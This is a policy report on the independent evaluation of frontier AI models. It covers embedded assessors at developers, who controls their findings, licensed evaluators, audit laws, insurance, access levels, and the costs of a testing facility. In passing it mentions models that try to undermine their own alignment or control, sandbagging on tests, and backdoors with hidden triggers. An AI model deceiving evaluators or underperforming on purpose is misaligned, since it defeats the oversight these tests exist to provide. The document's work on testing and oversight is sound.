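| OpenAI | Six people from Apollo Research | Four months, announced November 2026 | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | Public reports planned |
| OpenAI | Transluce staff | Six weeks, announced November 2026 | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Public findings planned |

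All six cases involve the same two developers. A company that is careless about safety has less reason to invite anyone in, so these results probably give too favorable a picture of the industry.

### What the host still controls

Assessors embedded at an AI developer are there with its permission. The developer can decide how long they stay, which tools they use and, under some agreements, what they publish. Inspectors at a nuclear plant, by contrast, are government officials, and the operator cannot make them leave.

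OpenAI used all of these powers in the Hugging Face investigation, even though METR found it forthcoming. OpenAI originally planned for two days on its premises, then invited the researchers back twice to fill gaps in the data. It set the dates they could examine, and its own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. The researchers could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the public report to thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

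METR took no payment apart from the computing credits, but it still felt some pressure. It explains in a footnote that it relies on good relationships with developers, and that its researchers knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although METR stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, which also shows that refusing a fee does not make an assessor fully independent of a host whose cooperation it will need again.

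The September pledges have not settled the matter. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but agreed that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable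 to determine whether the models can act against users.

Charnock and colleagues would limit the host's power through the terms of the agreement. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control over them. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable, and the assessors would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would answer for the developer's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as a last resort, to a government body.

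Other terms are meant to protect the assessors' judgment. Assessors would disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and accept no payment that depends on what they find. They might also have to wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. Evaluators could rotate staff or have colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings, to keep assessors from growing too close to the developer. The developer would promise not to sue over testing within the agreed scope, and assessors would keep their legal rights as whistleblowers.

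These terms would remove most of the limits that OpenAI placed on the Hugging Face investigation, but a developer has to accept them, and the companies that most need scrutiny are the least likely to. Charnock and colleagues concede that reporting to a government while bypassing the developer may be hard to arrange while assessments remain voluntary. They also consider attracting reluctant companies with an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, but they ultimately call for guarantees against this. Such guarantees are the better choice, because readers could not learn much from a program that published only the results its hosts liked.

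Apollo Research offers two modest remedies for restricted access. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims, so that a developer that withheld the evidence would be left with an unverified claim. Apollo also got OpenAI to agree that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This doesn't give Apollo the missing evidence, but it lets Apollo tell readers when a result is inconclusive because access was restricted.

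## The case for independent operators

Apollo says OpenAI narrowed a pilot that Apollo was running inside OpenAI. The White House stopped CAISI from publishing, which it could do because CAISI is part of the executive branch. Supporters of independent operators conclude that neither developers nor government agencies should run the tests, but they disagree about who should. Some would license private companies, while others prefer auditors, research centers under government contract, or bodies that insurers fund.

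In most of these proposals, the model can stay on the developer's machines, and the independent body provides the staff and makes the judgments. The proposals differ mainly in who picks that body and who pays it.

### Licensed private evaluators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls one version "regulatory markets". Under this system, described in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, governments would license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety standards, and AI developers would have to pay for their oversight. A government might decide, for example, that no model may give a novice serious help with a nerve agent. Each private regulator would then devise its own way of checking this, and developers would choose among the regulators. Supporters argue that legislators understand the models less well than the companies building them do, and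 that any fixed rule soon goes out of date. Competing regulators could change their methods without waiting for a new law.

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar model built around what it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which developers volunteer for verification and get a trusted label and some legal clarity in return. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that allows the state to approve up to five IVOs.

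In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed making verification compulsory for the largest companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. The bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

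In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about an earlier draft, a Fathom staff member called this kind of verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves". That is a generous description of the bill, which defines an assessment as a review of the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. An IVO must propose benchmarks and methods to get its license, and it can demand access to systems and staff, but the definition does not require it to run the model. Whether IVOs did their own testing or mostly read the developer's results would depend on rules the Commerce Department has yet to write.

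Anthropic (2026) proposes a looser arrangement in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Developers would keep running their own evaluations for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to engage at least one outside evaluator regularly. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models, question the company, and publish a review that states any disagreements. The evaluator would be more a reviewer than an operator, and the plan has much in common with testing inside the developer.

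Anthropic leaves several of the practical questions open:

- **Who licenses:** possibly nobody. Governments would publish standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system.
- **Who pays:** Anthropic suggests government money or a common industry fund, but does not rule out direct payment by the developer.
- **Where the tests run:** the framework does not specify a place. Outsiders with risky access, such as a model without its safeguards, would need security to match, which suggests that Anthropic expects some of them to work from their own systems.
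- **Who can block a release:** a government agency, under one of several options. It could act if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe.

To keep the agency from overreaching, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, the agency could object to a model's danger only if the developer or the evaluator had already found it. A mild review would then protect the developer from being blocked, which gives the developer a much stronger reason to look for a mild reviewer. Anthropic foresees this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would largely solve the problem, but Anthropic offers it only as a possibility.

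Anthropic also wants government to build the capacity to do evaluations itself, and says that a government evaluator might eventually replace the independent ones.

### Auditors and the Illinois law

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that private auditors with deep access to nonpublic information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge the developers' practices against outside standards. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

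The paper grades audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access, less reliance on the company's claims and a broader look at the organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so for now every audit depends to some extent on the company's honesty.

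Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get a thorough periodic review, while automated checks would monitor the parts that change daily.

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires annual audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

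Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and the state also gets a redacted copy.

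The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, chiefly that the developer write, publish and follow a safety framework. It does not have to include any test of a model. If a framework calls for extra safeguards only once a model can plan an entire biological attack unaided, an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed this rule even if the threshold was far too high. Stelling and colleagues gave the typical framework a score of 18%, so compliance with one is not very reassuring.

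The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. An embarrassing report on the company's own website may well be a stronger deterrent.

### Research centers between developers and the NSA

Mingyan Liu's plan, written for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, addresses a different concentration of power. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the executive order's threshold for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. If the threshold were badly chosen, no expert outside the government would be in a position to notice. Liu would have existing federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) assess models as outside reviewers between the developers and the agencies, while the agencies kept the final decision.

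Besides Lincoln Laboratory, the candidates include Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Liu argues that they have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the same agencies and have no stake in whether the government classifies a model as dangerous.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud computing services. Outside assessors examine the service, and officials decide whether to authorize it. Liu's version protects the assessor's independence better in one respect, because a cloud company usually hires its own FedRAMP assessor, whereas an AI developer would have no say in which FFRDC examined its model.

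FFRDCs are much less independent of the government, however. The Defense Department sponsors all four candidates, and it includes the NSA, whose judgment they would be checking. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. An engineer there could still tell the NSA that its benchmark was flawed, and sponsors do pay such centers for candid advice. But the benchmark is classified, so the public would probably never learn of the disagreement. Liu's proposal would help catch honest mistakes, but it would do less to guard against a government that wanted a particular answer.

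### Testers funded by those who bear the losses

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that crashes new cars at a center in Virginia and publishes the ratings. Insurers have a direct interest in knowing which cars protect the people inside them, because they pay part of the medical bill when a car protects its driver badly. They pay no matter which company built the car, so they have little reason to favor one manufacturer.

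The funding also leaves the institute free to design its own tests. In 2012 it introduced a crash test in which only a quarter of the car's front end strikes a rigid barrier, which the government's ratings did not cover. The first eleven cars tested were all from the luxury end of the market, and only three earned a rating of "good" or "acceptable". The institute generally buys its cars from dealers, so a manufacturer could not have prevented the test by refusing to supply one.

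Insurers' interests only partly match the public's. They care about the losses they cover, and competition eventually forces them to pass much of the saving from safer cars on to customers. Sharing the cost of one institute helps, because no single insurer has to pay for research that benefits them all. Other funders can also replace insurers. Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers first supported to test electrical goods, came to depend on manufacturers' fees.

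An AI version would lack two of the institute's advantages. It could buy access to released models, but not to unreleased ones or to the agents a company uses internally. And car insurers can compare crash ratings with claims from many real accidents, while the AI disasters people fear most have produced no claims.

### Developers choosing their own referees

Most of these schemes let the developer select and pay its evaluator. The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, argues that this gives evaluators a financial incentive that may conflict with high standards.

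Letting developers choose their evaluator can lower standards even when every evaluator is honest. If one evaluator finds serious fault with 10% of the models it examines and another with 30%, most developers will go to the first. The stricter evaluator will shrink or close, and the average standard will fall even though neither changed a finding. Evaluators who compete for developers' business have at least as much reason to compete on leniency as to improve their methods, which was the intended benefit of competition.

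Fathom replies that the government can revoke an evaluator's license if its work proves unreliable. The FRONTIER Act includes this power and also lets the Commerce Department order a further assessment to check an earlier one. The second power may be more useful because it could expose a lenient evaluator before anything went wrong. The threat of revocation is weaker when there are few evaluators. If only three firms held licenses, revoking one would leave that firm's clients without an evaluator, so officials would hesitate to do it.

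A more direct reply is to stop developers from choosing their own assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. Assessors would also rotate between companies after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Under their plan, no single company could punish an assessor by withdrawing its business. If contributions were voluntary, the companies could still withhold them together, so the plan would work best if the law required them to contribute.

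| Proposal | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What a lenient evaluator stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Its license |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Its reputation |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer, unless an agency assigns one | Unsettled | Its rating or qualification |
| Liu's FFRDC proposal | Defense Department | Government | Its sponsor's confidence |
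| Common fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Future work from the fund |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | The insurer's money |

### Whether insurers would choose better

As an alternative, the AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. A developer could still shop around for an insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the resulting claims. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. There is a practical case for this protection, since a small firm could not survive a billion-dollar claim and might otherwise refuse the work, but it removes most of the financial penalty for being wrong.

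Insurance gives the right incentive only up to the amount the insurer can lose. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer with $2 billion in capital can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than this on testing. It would take seriously a fault that might cost $50 million, but neglect the catastrophes that motivate most frontier testing.

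Trout (2024) proposes dealing with such losses through a mandatory government program that would charge developers an indemnity fee for each training run above a certain size. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, roughly the processing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Effective compute is easy to measure, but a fee based on it alone would charge careful and careless developers the same amount for equally large models. The program would also return risk pricing to a government agency, although outside experts would help model the risk.

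Insurers also lack information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. The AI customers it describes are mostly businesses that use the technology, and verification should be easier with a handful of developers. If the law required coverage, an insurer could refuse to sell a policy until its testers had examined the model. The insurer would then need the same staff, access and computing power as any other evaluator.

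An employee of an AI insurance company, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely use legal maneuvers to shield their customers from liability. Both approaches can reduce an insurer's losses, and hiring a good lawyer may cost less than a month of testing.

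## Who gets access, and on what terms

Insurers, auditors, research centers and government agencies would all need permission to use a model in order to test it. Public ownership of the testing facility does not settle who gets that permission. A public facility can still turn people away, make them wait, or let them keep their results private. The US government faced all of these choices when it built wind tunnels for private companies after the Second World War.

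### Public tunnels for private aircraft

Engineers use wind tunnels to measure the forces that moving air exerts on a model aircraft. Jet engines created a need for supersonic tunnels, and large ones use enormous power. The Germans had been building one near Munich that would have needed 100,000 horsepower. In late 1945 an official at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government research agency that later became NASA, proposed a center that would draw up to 2 million horsepower, or about 1.5 gigawatts, which is more than most nuclear reactors produce. According to Alex Roland's history of the NACA, *Model Research*, aircraft companies were unable or unwilling to build such expensive tunnels. They wanted the government to pay for them and let companies use them.

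The companies also cared about who would be in charge. The Army Air Forces had a rival plan, and manufacturers feared that a military center would take over development work they regarded as their own. They also disliked how much control the NACA had exercised over prototype testing during the war. Neither plan would get far in Congress without the industry's support, so both agencies agreed to include tunnels for the companies. A panel chaired by a Douglas Aircraft engineer merged the plans into one that would have cost more than $2 billion, but Congress eventually authorized less than a tenth of that.

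The *Unitary Wind Tunnel Plan Act of 1949* authorized $136 million for new supersonic tunnels at the NACA's laboratories. NACA staff would operate the tunnels but had to make them "available primarily to industry" for testing models of new aircraft and missiles. They had to schedule tests to suit industry's requirements and allocate time "in accordance with the public interest", with emphasis on the needs of each military service and some consideration for civilian needs. The House Armed Services Committee described the NACA's role as housekeeping, and the agency's own researchers did not have first claim on the tunnels it owned.

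The law set no shares for military and private projects, which were often hard to tell apart. A company testing a new fighter was working both for itself and for the Air Force. The Comptroller General's *Report on Study of United States Government Wind Tunnels* (1954) counts companies' requests for tunnel time as part of the military's because most of them came from military projects. Groups that included Army, Navy and Air Force members handled allocation and priority.

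In fiscal year 1953, before the new tunnels opened, the Air Force got all the time it needed in the largest supersonic tunnels, which belonged to the NACA, while the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics got 12% of what it needed. The Comptroller General expected the new tunnels, running three shifts a day, to end the shortage by fiscal year 1956. Roland found that companies never used the new tunnels enough to keep the NACA's own researchers out. Spare capacity seems to have settled a dispute over access that the wording of the law had left open.

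NASA replaced the NACA in 1958, and the codified law on NASA's website still gives industry the same claim on the tunnels. Under the agency's 1986 rules, *Development Work for Industry in NASA Wind Tunnels*, a company had to show why it needed the test and why only a NASA tunnel would do. NASA approved the test program, and its staff or contractors normally ran it, but the company could choose the number and order of runs within limits set by safety, energy and time. NASA generally refused foreign companies whose tests had no connection to American interests.

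When a company tested its own project, NASA produced a single set of final results, which became the company's property. The company had to lend NASA a copy if NASA later wanted to see them. Tests requested by a government agency had different terms, including different pricing, and the results went to both the agency and its contractor. The 2008 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations still included these rules.

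A public AI laboratory run on the terms for company projects would do little more than serve developers. A company could have government staff test its model for dangerous capabilities and leave with the only copy of the results. Such secrecy was reasonable for an aircraft company hiding an unfinished wing design from rivals, but it would defeat the purpose of a test meant to show the government or the public whether a model is dangerous.

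The government also had a bargaining advantage in 1949 that an AI agency lacks, because companies needed its wind tunnels and it could attach conditions to their use. Frontier developers already own or rent far more processors than any of the proposed public laboratories would have, so they can decline to use a public facility. Such a facility might go unused unless the law required developers to use it or it offered something they could not get elsewhere, such as classified expertise.

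### Who goes first

If developers did come, the facility would need rules for deciding whose tests to run first. The Energy Department allocates time by merit at its scientific user facilities, such as the X-ray sources at its national laboratories. Researchers from universities, companies and other countries can propose experiments, and outside scientists review the proposals. Researchers who intend to publish generally use the machines for free, but a company can keep its results secret if it pays the full cost.

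These terms would suit academics studying models already on the market but would work badly for tests before release. Calls for proposals typically come two or three times a year, whereas a developer that follows Executive Order 14409 gives the government access for at most 30 days. Scientific merit is also a poor way to choose which models to test, because a routine check of a dangerous new model might be the most important use of the machines that month even if it taught scientists nothing new.

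The Defense Department maintains its major test ranges mainly for its own weapons programs, which take priority. Other agencies, allied governments and private companies use the remaining time. A national security laboratory that tested AI would probably operate similarly. If an intelligence agency urgently needed the processors to study a new Chinese model, a university team testing for deception would have to wait. That may be the right decision, but a laboratory that advertises itself as shared should tell the university beforehand how often this is likely to happen.

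A facility could reserve some of its machines for urgent official tests and let everyone else compete for the rest. Officials facing a deadline could then not take machine time away from outside researchers. The drawback is that some of the reserved machines would sit idle in months with few urgent tests.

### How much of the model a tester can see

Even a tester with a guaranteed place needs to know what the developer will provide. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the tester has.

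Black-box access can include much more than an ordinary customer gets. The tester might receive versions of the model saved during training or a version that never learned to refuse harmful requests, read the model's written reasoning, and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's internal workings, such as the log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token.

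Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular harmful one-word answer. A black-box tester who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. A tester with access to log-probabilities can read the answer's probability from a single query. Log-probabilities are harder to use for long answers, which can express the same harmful idea in many ways, but they can still make results more precise without more samples.

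Grey-box access can also let the tester fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on the tester's own data. This can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. White-box access also lets the tester read and change the model's internal activity. A tester might use it to look for signs of sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Researchers have shown that these methods are useful on open models, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

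Disclosure varies just as much. A developer might give an evaluator only a yes-or-no statement about its internal results, as when OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. At the other extreme, the developer would hand over full internal reports, test transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data. Fuller disclosure lets the evaluator check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

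Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, details of safeguards, basic statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
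| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities and fine-tuning | Adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings the model runs with | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internal activity and safety filters | Adds full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, when the release decision depends on the result |

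Evaluators often get much less time than even AL1 provides. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week or two, a tester can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot build new tests or repeat those that failed. Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, because testers need fewer samples when they can see log-probabilities. But extra time is a poor substitute for deeper access. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find from the outside however long the tester looks.

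The table's suggested uses require someone to judge how risky a model is before deciding how closely outsiders may examine it, and that judgment will usually rest on the developer's own tests. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the model will look like a minor update and get the shallowest outside check. A developer could avoid this by giving outsiders AL2 access to every major new model by default, whatever its own tests found.

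Charnock and colleagues believe AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Developers may be more worried, since a leak would harm them. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. The paper's suggested precautions include temporary accounts, records of everything a tester does, and limits on each tester's access. These are sensible and common in other industries, but they take up the developer's staff time.

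### What European rules require

The European Union goes further than the United States in legally requiring developers to give access. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. It also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can do this when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks. In the United States, CAISI has no comparable right and relies on developers' agreement.

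The Commission's power applies to investigations, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers most outside testing before release. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a search finds nobody qualified. They must give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time.

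The European Code treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. The American executive order sets a similar period, 30 days, but as a maximum. A drawback of longer tests is that the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the evaluator saw.

The Code is much vaguer about the depth of access. Evaluators should get the system prompt, training data and past test results where these are appropriate to the risk and the method. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement. A developer could argue that black-box access is enough for almost any model.

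Their reading also depends partly on what companies already do. Since AL1 is meant to reflect best practice, the minimum would rise if several developers started offering log-probabilities to evaluators, but it could stay low for years if none did. A regulator that wants deeper access would do better to specify it than to wait for companies to offer it voluntarily.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

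Access can be just as unequal when governments test models together. To examine this, Adan and colleagues built a framework called PAAI, for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power is the authority over design and infrastructure described earlier, and Independence has the same meaning as before. Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use the infrastructure, and Adequacy covers whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform.

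They first applied the framework to projects in Africa. From more than 200 candidate sources they assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve projects, which fell into three groups:

- **Contributing to other people's evaluations (four projects).** In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study designed and analyzed in Spain.
- **Designing evaluations without controlling the infrastructure (five projects).** The African research community Masakhane designed Uhura, a test in six African languages, but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their APIs. OpenAI provided free credits, and several of the co-authors worked there. Two other projects in this group reviewed existing evidence and ran no models.
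- **Controlling the design and at least part of the infrastructure (three projects).** Sunbird AI in Uganda, for example, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time.

The projects had trouble keeping their support going more often than they had trouble getting hardware. The Spanish team needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, and Sunbird needed very little computing power. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support. None of the access programs that the projects used renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

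Only two projects achieved high independence, Sunbird and a South African study of sentiment in tweets. Both teams controlled the design and the infrastructure, and they worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, which no company could take away. None of the twelve projects is recorded as having had access to an unreleased model or to the internal workings of a closed one. The African cases therefore offer little evidence about how to achieve high independence when testing someone else's frontier model.

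Adan and colleagues concede that the link they find between infrastructure and independence is partly built into their definitions. They also find that design authority alone brings at most partial independence. This finding also follows from their coding rules, which rate any team as partially independent if it controls its design and publications but relies on infrastructure someone else can withdraw. The study records who could cut off an evaluator's access, but it doesn't record whether anyone did so after a bad result.

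The ten AI safety institutes' joint exercises are more informative because the researchers recorded separately who designed the tests and who ran the models. The first exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot. The second, in February 2025, covered ten languages and hacking. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking.

| Institute | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
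|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Commented on the analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | Unknown | Led, ran models | Language work |
| Australia | Unknown | Designed new parts, ran models | Designed new parts, ran models |
| France | Unknown | Designed new parts | Designed new parts, ran models |
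| Korea | Unknown | Language work | Designed new parts, ran models |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Commented on the analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Unknown | Language work | Language work |
| Kenya | Unknown | Language work | Designed new parts |

Some institutes other than the leads also ran models, and national wealth does not explain which ones did. Canada has no recorded model runs and spent much of its time translating and checking answers in Cantonese and Farsi, a role similar to Kenya's in the second exercise. The EU AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed. In the third exercise, four non-lead institutes designed new parts, and all but Kenya also ran models.

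Developers' secrecy does not explain the pattern in the language tests either. Singapore ran those tests on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, whose weights anyone can download. Gemma is small enough to run on a single high-end processor, so Kenya's institute could in principle have run it without asking a developer for anything, although it would still have needed the processor and Singapore's scoring tools. In these tests, at least, how the institutes divided the work mattered more than access to the model.

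That division may have been voluntary. Having one institute run all the tests keeps conditions the same, and Kenya and Canada may have preferred to contribute language skills. The published documents do not show whether it was voluntary, and an institute may have run a model without their recording it. The pilot report names only its three leads, so the other seven institutes' roles are unknown. Kenya's two exercises are also among the twelve African projects, so the joint tests are not an entirely separate check on the African findings.

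Still, the division may have made errors harder to correct. In the third exercise, automated scores of the models' answers differed from human reviewers' scores 15% to 41% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring. In most risk categories, the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could recognize bad scores in Kiswahili, but the lead institutes controlled the scoring. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, had no institute in the network. Giving Kenya more control would have given the scoring tools to people who could spot the mistakes, though the study does not show that this would have fixed the scores.

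Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should get models and computing power directly, lead at least one group of tests, and be free to publish separately and reuse the data afterward. They also want the terms written down and set for several years. Most of this would be easy with downloadable models. With an unreleased model, the developer would have to trust ten institutes instead of one or two, and the model or its secrets could leak from any of them. If the developer refused, as it reasonably might, the institutes could let every member inspect the full records and request repeat runs, while only the lead institute handled the model.

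## Who pays for the facility

A high price can keep testers out of a facility as effectively as a refusal. But somebody has to pay for the building, the processors and the staff, even in months with few tests. These are indirect costs, or overhead. Direct costs are those a particular test causes, such as the computing power it uses. A facility that charges for both can get into financial trouble when testing slows down, as several American facilities have.

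### What one evaluation costs

Testers rarely publish the cost of a single evaluation, but what they have disclosed about their budgets and token use allows a rough estimate.

Computing power can be cheap. In the UK AI Security Institute's earlier hacking tests, 50 million tokens cost about $10. At that price, a total of 200 attempts at the 20 week-long tasks described earlier, with 2 billion tokens per attempt, would cost $80,000. The newest models may cost more per token, and some work, such as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, uses far more computing power.

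Staff usually cost more. The institute spends at most about $850,000 a year per technical employee, or roughly $16,000 a week. The staff costs below use that rate for other organizations too, so they are approximate. The rate includes a share of the institute's overhead, so it is much higher than a tester's salary.

| Evaluation | Staff time | Staff cost (estimate) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hacking tasks, ten attempts each (hypothetical) | Five people, four weeks | $330,000 | $10,000 |
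| 20 week-long tasks, ten attempts each (hypothetical) | Five people, four weeks | $330,000 | $80,000 |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days on site | $60,000 | $400,000 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Six people, four months | $1.7 million | Unknown |

CAISI's average cost per evaluation is probably no higher than the typical figure here. If it had spent $10 million a year for two years only on its first 40 evaluations, each would have cost $500,000.

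### Why fewer tests mean a higher price

Suppose a facility has to recover all its costs from its users. Let F be the yearly cost of keeping it open, d the direct cost of one test, and n the number of tests in a year. The price of a test is then:

p = F/n + d

When n falls, each remaining user has to pay a larger share of F. Some of them leave, which raises the price again.

The proposed CAISI+ budget of $67–155 million a year can serve as an illustration, though not as a forecast. Assume that the whole budget is fixed, since the staff draw their salaries whether or not a model arrives, and that each test adds $100,000 in computing costs. (The real center would also do research and handle emergencies, so charging all of this to tests is a simplification.)

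| Tests a year | Price per test, $67 million budget | Price per test, $155 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.44 million | $3.2 million |
| 25 | $2.78 million | $6.3 million |

Suppose developers would order 60 tests a year if they were free, and one fewer for every $50,000 added to the price. With the smaller budget, the center expects 50 tests and charges $1.44 million for each. Developers order only 31, so the next year it has to charge $2.26 million. They order 15, the price rises to $4.57 million, and they order none.

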